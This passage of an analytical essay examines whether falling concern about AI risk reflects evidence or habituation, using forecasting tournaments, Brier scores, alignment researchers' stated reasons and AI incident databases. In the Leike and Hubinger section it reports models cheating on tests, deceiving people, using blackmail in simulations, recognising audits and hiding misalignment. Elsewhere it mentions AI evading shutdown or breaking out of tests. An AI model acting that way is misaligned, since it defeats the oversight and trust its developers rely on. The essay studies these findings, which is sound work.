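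Among the questions due by 2030, superforecasters and experts both ranked highest the question of whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely. Among later events, the superforecasters would learn most from whether AI unintentionally killed more than a million people and the world failed to respond effectively. The experts would learn most from whether anyone had built a highly capable, aligned AI by 2070.

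None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The top 2030 question scored highly among superforecasters largely because one of them gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but thought it would increase the risk a hundredfold. A firmer result is that the experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those about 2030. The later questions would settle 5.9 per cent of their uncertainty on average, against 0.63 per cent for the earlier ones. These experts should therefore not expect any single development in the 2020s to reassure them much. A large fall in their concern before 2030 would need many small pieces of good news or something that nobody had thought to ask about.

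Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has hosted ten of these questions since August 2024. People who forecast on them and record how the answers would change their view of the risk can later check whether their view changed as they said it would.

### People who depart from their own lists

There is some evidence that people don't update as they said they would. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 project. Three cited the growing political attention to AI after GPT-4's release as a reason, and one of these went from 60 to 30 per cent. Yet the worried group had often said that particular policies wouldn't affect their estimates much. For example, most of them expected the US government to require testing of AI models by 2030, but the median participant gave the same estimate whether or not it did.

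This isn't necessarily inconsistent. A surge of political interest is broader than any one rule, and a new rule can be a sign either that governments are controlling the danger or that the danger has become too obvious to ignore. But a 30-point fall needs a fuller explanation when its cause was missing from the list, and "policymakers are paying attention" is also the kind of news that people worried about AI would like to hear.

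The lists themselves can be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would follow if AI caused two disasters by 2030, with the second killing more people than the first. After about ten minutes on the question, the worried participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe rose to 37 per cent. After about an hour, it was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without the disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. A person who hasn't thought carefully about a variable may not know whether it should raise or lower their estimate, so departing from a hasty list is weak evidence of habituation.

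### Reasons for worrying less about alignment

Most people never list what would lower their concern, so others can examine only the reasons they give after it has fallen. A reason is more convincing if the person mentioned it before their concern fell and if it applies to models more capable than today's, since most accounts of catastrophe involve such models.

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave unusually specific reasons for becoming more optimistic. Early in 2025 he had become nervous about models that developers had trained heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Several of these models cheated on tests, deceived people or used blackmail in simulations. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, but he says it "didn't age well". By January 2026 he was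 more optimistic than he had ever been.

| Leike's reason | Did he name it in advance? | Does it apply to more capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment stayed manageable as reinforcement learning increased | He named the worry in the memo | Partly, but the increase isn't finished |
| Models did better in automated audits during 2025 | He mentions no target set beforehand | Only while people can check the results |
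| Simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of misconduct | He mentions no target set beforehand | Only if developers can detect the misconduct |
| AI can nearly do alignment research itself | Yes, it was his team's goal at OpenAI in 2023 | Yes, if people can trust the research |

In the audits, one model puts another in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, while a third judges the result. Good scores could mean only that models had learned to recognize tests. Leike's evidence against this covers one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which became less suspicious of tests and better behaved when Anthropic removed training data that had made it suspicious.

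Leike's concern rose after bad results and fell after good ones within a year, as we would expect from calibrated updating. But outsiders can't read the memo, so they can't tell whether he had said beforehand what would reassure him.

His colleague Evan Hubinger had argued two months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that results like these are weak evidence about the future. Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but he argues that people can still read and understand what they do, and that the misaligned ones have been easy to catch, often because they wrote out their bad intentions. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better. Developers also correct the faults they find, so audit scores should improve even if there are others they can't find.

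Good audit results can justify some relief while also raising the probability that alignment becomes hard later. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance that alignment is easy throughout is 40 per cent, the chance that it becomes hard only when models are too capable for humans to check is 40 per cent, and the chance that it is already hard is 20 per cent. Suppose also that the probability of good audit results is 30 per cent if alignment is already hard and 90 per cent otherwise. After good results, the three chances should be 46, 46 and 8 per cent. The total probability that alignment is hard, now or later, falls from 60 to 54 per cent, but the probability that it becomes hard later rises from 40 to 46 per cent.

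Leike accepts that today's work is alignment "on easy mode" and that the problem is unsolved for superhuman models, so his optimism depends mostly on the last reason in the table. He argues that people only need to align an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still check, and that this researcher can then work out how to align its successors. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that the hard problems may arrive before such a researcher does, or leave it too little time to solve them. A reader of Leike's essay adds that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas rival groups of human scientists catch each other's errors.

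Hubinger has lowered one of his own estimates. In early 2024 he named three ways models might become misaligned and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. He gave 5 to 10 per cent to ordinary pre-training, in which models learn to predict text; 10 to 15 per cent to reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character; and 20 to 25 per cent to training on long tasks that reward gaining power. Developers have since greatly scaled up pre-training without producing the misalignment he feared, and he now gives it 1 to 5 per cent.

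This is a good example of updating on a variable named in advance. It also shows that one reassuring result may justify only a small drop in the overall estimate of risk. If the three dangers are independent and the other two estimates haven't changed, the midpoints of his ranges imply that the overall risk fell from 37 to 34 per cent.

Hubinger says that heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, would bring the danger closer. This gives him some defence against a possible charge that he always places it just beyond the newest model. If developers do this training for years and no power-seeking models appear, he should lower the 20 to 25 per cent as well. This commitment will be hard to check, because he doesn't say how much training would be enough and outsiders often can't see how a company trains its models.

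Overall danger may not fall when alignment improves. In March 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. His graphs illustrate his intuitions, not data. A list of variables that predict catastrophe should therefore include capability as well as alignment.

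Another variable is how much effort people put into preventing catastrophe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". If so, anyone who worries less because capable people are working on the problem should worry more if those people do less.

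## Forecast records: what was predicted and what happened

A person can faithfully follow their own account of the danger and still be wrong about the world. Forecast records help reveal such errors because they compare what people expected with what happened. If the people who have become calmer about AI predicted the last few years better than those who stayed alarmed, that is some reason to think the calmer people learned something. If they predicted worse, their claim to have updated on the evidence is harder to believe.

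A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70 per cent of the things they call 70 per cent likely come true. The *Brier score* measures how far their probabilities were from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. Someone who says 30 per cent every morning is calibrated and scores 0.21. Someone who says 90 per cent on a quarter of mornings and 10 per cent on the rest can be equally well calibrated, but scores 0.09, and their forecasts are much more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

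### A tournament from 2022

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how unlikely both groups had thought the AI results were:

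| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time.

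The experts were clearly less wrong. Multiplying the probabilities for the four results would favour them by about 65 to 1, but this would overstate the evidence, because the results are closer to one surprise than to four. Language models improved at many things at once, so anyone who underestimated one result was likely to underestimate the others.

Experts also expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

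Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The experts had also been less wrong about AI progress, which can make their worry seem better founded.

The results for individuals don't support that conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks, and none were statistically significant. So neither reassured nor alarmed people can claim that the best forecasters share their view.

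Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging AI risk. With at most 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually have gone undetected. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill only roughly, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without special insight into whether people can control a very capable machine.

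### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would do in 2025. This was an alarmed group. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks:

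| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 per cent and gave the forecasters some help. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 per cent below the eventual result.

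The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the only one of the five benchmarks that directly tests a dangerous capability. Even people who were very worried about AI underestimated how quickly it would get better at hacking. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

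Respondents could also give a range they were 80 per cent sure would contain the answer. If they were calibrated, about 80 per cent of the ranges should have contained it. The share was 87 per cent for SWE-bench Verified and 70 per cent for Cybench, but only 58 per cent for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. That revenue reached $30.4 billion a year, against a median forecast of $16 billion. These shares are a weak test of calibration because everyone forecast the same seven outcomes.

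The group also overestimated how worried other people would become. The median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 per cent did.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute used its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask experts when AI would solve another or substantially help to. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of 277 experts was a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

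Experts who gave low figures often argued that these problems need new ideas and that existing kinds of AI could only apply known techniques. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June of that year that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

AI took about a year to settle two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that up to 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI had assigned its agents all six, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked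 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

Other forecasts had given later dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question required AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

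Scoring the LEAP forecasts is not straightforward. For its question about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. If people had help, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have made it without AI.

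The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but says a rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come. The institute won't award a prize until at least two years after publication. If LEAP waits for the prize, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI had solved two of the problems by 2026.

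| Forecaster | Probability by end of 2027 | Brier score if the 2026 proofs count | Brier score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and LEAP panellist | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Mayland's forecast is either the worst or the best of the three. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he had read Clay's rules and "pretty much ruled this out" for 2027 because of the two-year wait. He wasn't especially sceptical about AI, since he gave 40 per cent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. Todd's forecast was 7 per cent, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

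Someone's reasons therefore matter as much as their score. If they were calm because they thought AI couldn't produce original mathematics, they have lost that reason, whatever LEAP decides. Someone who expected slow paperwork has learned much less.

### What the panel revised in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before either of the mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Despite the title, LEAP had no earlier forecasts to compare these with, because it had not asked this question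 before.

The panel did revise its forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040. The forecast used a scale that rates technologies by importance, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

As a group, superforecasters had underestimated AI most in the 2022 tournament, and they now made the larger correction, as we would expect if they were learning from their mistakes. Not all participants revised upward; 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by as much. The forecasts also concerned AI's importance rather than its harm. Most experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so somebody could raise their forecast of its impact while becoming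 less concerned.

Progress soon outpaced the panel's forecasts again on at least one measure. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with at least 80 per cent success, measured by the time they would take a human expert. The panel's experts expected this to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid take-off, also moved its dates slightly earlier.

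Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. Todd recounts that LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75 per cent by 2030, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd finds that the people who were too optimistic were mainly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly so.

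Anyone who became less concerned because they expected AI progress to slow is therefore relying on a kind of forecast with a poor record. If they also accept LEAP's conditional forecasts, in which faster progress means more risk, their risk estimate should have gone up.

### Forecasts of harm

People can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about how much damage it will cause. The more reassuring economic forecasts have been right so far. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

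A fair comparison of alarmed and reassured people would need more than this. The scorecard below counts a forecast only if it came from an identifiable person or group, gave a probability, and concerned harm, misbehaviour or an official rating of how dangerous a model is. Its deadline also had to have passed by 5 December 2026. The forecasts in the last three rows don't meet all these criteria, but they show where later scores might come from.

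| Forecast | Source | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium in 2025 | Mostly alarmed survey group | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025 | Same group | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy risk level from low to medium in 2025 | Same group | 65% | Happened | 0.12 |
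| AI raises unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years of May 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (alarmed) | None ("could") | Open until 2030 | – |
| White-collar employment grows by 2% by 2030 | Median LEAP expert (more reassured) | Median forecast | Open until 2030 | – |
| METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk | 1% | Open until 2030 | – |

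The first three forecasts come from the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, and the next two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The three forecasts that count have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent each time. The alarmed group underestimated biological and chemical threats, mainly because many respondents didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. A less worried forecaster who gave each of the three a 20 per cent chance would have scored 0.64.

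This is slim evidence in the alarmed group's favour. All three outcomes were decisions by one company, OpenAI, in one year, and OpenAI controls the scale. The survey also asked about a fourth category, persuasion, but OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025. The ratings describe what a model could help somebody do, so a "high" rating for biological threats doesn't mean that anybody has made a weapon.

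The rule also leaves out wrong predictions made without numbers, such as those in the memo that raised worries about reinforcement learning and that Jan Leike says aged badly. Scoring only numerical forecasts favours whichever side made its wrong predictions in vaguer terms.

There seems to be no comparable set of dated forecasts of harm by reassured authors. Without one, the claim that calmer people have predicted harm better rests mostly on the fact that no large disasters have happened.

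### Why predicting "no change" scores well

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. In a study described by Medical Xpress (2024), more than two-thirds of COVID models also did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

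For rare disasters, this rule's advantage comes partly from the scoring. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2 per cent every year and another says zero. In a year without the disaster, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second gets zero, the best possible score. There is an 82 per cent chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, and the forecaster who said zero will then have the better record.

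The Brier score hardly distinguishes a 2 per cent risk from no risk, even when disasters occur, although a government should treat the two very differently. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of disaster at 2 per cent every year for a century, and another puts it at zero. If there is one disaster, their total scores are exactly the same. If there are two, which is the number to expect at a 2 per cent risk, the first forecaster scores 1.96 and the second scores 2, where lower is better.

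A logarithmic score is harsher. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. When the disaster happens, the careful forecaster, who gave it a 2% chance, receives a penalty of 3.9, and the other, who gave it a 0% chance, receives an infinite penalty. But neither score can reveal the second forecaster's mistake until a disaster happens.

Forecasts also tend to fail when they matter most. COVID models were least accurate during the waves of the pandemic and predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising, according to UMass Amherst. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16 per cent named the event that moved markets. Even a good average can hide such failures. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an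 analysis of about a million forecasting questions and contracts, in which probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about whether the worried or the sceptical forecasters are right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. If the worried group's risk were spread evenly over the period, it would be about 0.3 per cent a year, leaving about a 99 per cent chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe. The sceptics' forecast implies a chance of almost 100 per cent. Three and a half years without a catastrophe therefore favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and by even less if most of the danger comes later.

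Forecasts of smaller and more frequent harms would produce a useful record much sooner. For example, people could estimate how many times AI agents will delete data without permission or break out of a test next year, and how much damage these incidents will do. To score those forecasts, somebody would have to count the incidents the same way every year.

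## Incident records: counting events and measuring their severity

Even if somebody counted AI incidents the same way every year, the count could fall while the harm increased. In an invented example, the first year has 100 incidents, each with a severity of 1. The second year has only 60, but one of them has a severity of 500 (the other 59 have a severity of 1):

| | Incidents | Total harm | Average harm per incident |
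|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Year two | 60 | 559 | 9.3 |
| Change | −40% | +459% | +832% |

Someone who watches only the number of incidents will worry less after the second year, and can cite a real 40 per cent fall. This can happen without habituation, because they have updated on a count that leaves out most of the harm, much as NASA did when it counted safe returns.

### Why a few quiet years prove little

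Harm is *heavy-tailed* when a few very large events make up much of the total, as with earthquakes and wars. A standard model of this is the Pareto distribution:

probability that an incident's severity is at least x = x^(−1.1)

In this example, the lowest possible severity is 1 and the exponent, 1.1, is invented. Half of all incidents have a severity below 1.9, but the average severity is 11. Only about one incident in 930 reaches a severity of 500, yet incidents at least that severe account for 54 per cent of the harm in the long run.

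At 60 incidents a year, this model gives a 72 per cent chance that five years will pass without an incident this severe. Suppose somebody initially thinks that this model and a milder one, in which incidents never get that severe, are equally likely. Five years without a severe incident should raise their confidence in the milder model only from 50 to 58 per cent. Even if severe incidents made up 1 per cent of the total, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among the 300 incidents in those five years.

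The severe incident in year two also gives someone who already accepted the heavy-tailed model little reason to think AI became more dangerous between the two years, though someone who thought such incidents impossible has to change their mind completely. Under that model, the chance of having a severe incident was about 10 per cent in year one, which had 100 incidents, and 6 per cent in year two.

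Nobody knows whether a Pareto distribution fits AI incidents, or what the right exponent would be. A record without a catastrophe can't settle either question, because it contains only the smaller events.

### What the public records contain

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors group news stories and other submissions into incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. So anyone who has become calmer since 2024 can't cite a falling total as the reason.

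The totals are hard to interpret, because an entry can be almost any size. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and says that the database doesn't rule on every factual claim. In March 2026 the OECD's monitor logged a study of nearly 700 cases as a single "AI incident", titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026). The monitor's automatic classifier labelled most news articles about the study as incidents, but one only as a hazard, on the grounds that "no direct harm has been reported".

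Incident monitors can also count one event more than once. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the OECD's monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so it may treat later coverage of an old event as a new event.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AIID's entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains how a language model applies it. The model first summarizes the reports on an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates each harm in categories such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. This second step uses only the list, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings.

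In spot checks, roughly 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, a large gap on a five-point scale. But people also disagree with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. That is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few to judge the models with much confidence.

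A five-point scale also understates how much worse the most severe incidents are. The 59 minor incidents in the invented second year would each score 1 and the disaster would score 5. Anyone who added up the scores would get 100 for the first year and 64 for the second, and conclude that harm had fallen by 36 per cent. Mylius also doesn't claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so a 4 for privacy may not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

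It is safer to count only the incidents above some level of severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number with moderate or high severity in several categories has risen every year since 2012, and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that the share of "negligible" ratings for toxic and malicious content has been shrinking for seven years. The content may have got worse, or journalists may have stopped writing about the trivial cases. In the second case, the average severity of recorded incidents could rise because people have got used to the mild ones.

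### Three reasons for a count to change

The number of incidents in a record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use of a product triples, harm per use halves, and the share of harm that gets recorded falls by a third, the incident count stays the same even though actual harm has risen by half.

Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to compare a news-based count with a better one. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AIID from 2019 to early 2025. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series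 was only 0.12, and allowing for late news reports didn't raise it much.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID's count was roughly flat, but incidents per million miles, based on the state's mileage figures, seemed to fall. The fall wasn't statistically significant, so it may have been chance. Still, someone who became less worried about self-driving cars in those years could have had a decent reason that the raw count didn't show.

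### Separating harm from exposure

For most kinds of AI harm, nobody publishes anything like the mileage figures. Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for making do with what there is. It compares two periods, and starts with a question in a fixed form:

Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in each period, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. The first tier is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a crash register. The second is an estimate that combines several partial sources. The third is a plausible range given by experts. If their range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst abstains, which is the fourth tier. Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates.

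Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together determine the class:

| Class | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |
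| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain | – | Collect better data |

Mengesha and colleagues try this out on chatbots and self-harm. They consider conversations in which people in the United States ask a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask how many such conversations in 2024 and in 2025 had the chatbot encourage these or fail to discourage them.

They first searched the AIID with a language model to get a minimum for the harm. The search found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because one record can describe many cases, they also used the model to estimate the number of harms described in each. The totals were 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

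Both 2024 records were individual suicides. Of the 12 records from 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three were composite stories about a wider problem. Two of the composite stories accounted for almost the entire total. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

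The number of records rose sixfold, while the harm count rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of two records about large numbers of users or chatbots. The OECD's monitor gave eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, one harm remained in 2024 and four in 2025. Depending on the database and the method, measured harm grew by a factor of 4 or 50,000, so someone could have chosen a figure to support either alarm or reassurance.

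Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on second-tier evidence. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, estimating that there were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate that a chatbot's response was undesirable 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year.

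| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The class is therefore "mitigating", with medium confidence. To test how robust this classification was, the researchers ran a simulation in which the true harm could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, and the exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5. The class was "mitigating" in 58.6 per cent of the draws, "unclassifiable" in 31.6 per cent and "escalating" in 9.8 per cent.

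The weakest assumption is that other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. If a third of the 2025 conversations were with chatbots that hadn't improved, the rate for that year would be about 42 per cent instead of 33 per cent. The rate would still have fallen, but there would have been about 5 million undesirable responses. OpenAI's tests also used especially difficult conversations, so the real rates may have been lower in both years.

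Someone deciding whether to let a teenager use a chatbot would care mostly about the rate, and could reasonably be less worried than in 2024. A health official who has to plan for the total would have reason to be more worried. Neither has habituated, but the official would be wrong to cite the falling rate as a reason to do less.

Exposure adjustment doesn't account for severity, either. The method counts a bland answer that fails to discourage someone the same as a conversation that ends in a death. The average response could have improved while the few worst conversations became more dangerous.

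It also works least well for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. This gap matters because hacking is among the AI abilities that most worry people concerned about catastrophe.

### Correcting for delay and attention

Abraham and colleagues borrow from the way health agencies track an epidemic when tests are scarce and reports come in late. They make three corrections to the AIID's counts. The first is for delay. Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to appear as reports, so the most recent months always look too quiet, and the model estimates how many incidents are still to come. The other two are for exposure and media attention. For deepfakes, the model has roughly this form:

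log(expected incidents) = a + log(exposure) + b × media attention

Here a and b are numbers estimated from the data, and attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". If there are more incidents than the formula predicts, the excess is a sign that risk has risen for some other reason.

The raw count of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The corrected series rose about a year earlier, in March 2022, and was still high 43 months later. Someone relying on the raw count would have felt calm for most of the year between the two increases.

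The corrections depend on the quality of the measurements behind them. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The correction for attention can also be too large. If people search for "deepfake" because deepfakes are doing more harm, the model will attribute part of that harm to publicity.

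After comparing their results for self-driving cars with California's reports, Abraham and colleagues concluded that the model can't determine the risk by itself. They propose that a panel of experts use it, along with their knowledge of the industry, to place each kind of harm in one of six phases. These run from no known cases, through rare cases, rapid expansion and a persistent problem that safeguards either have or haven't contained, to rare cases under control. But a panel that has been reading incident reports for years might call a problem contained because its members are used to it, so adding a few newcomers would be an easy precaution.

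### When reporting habituates

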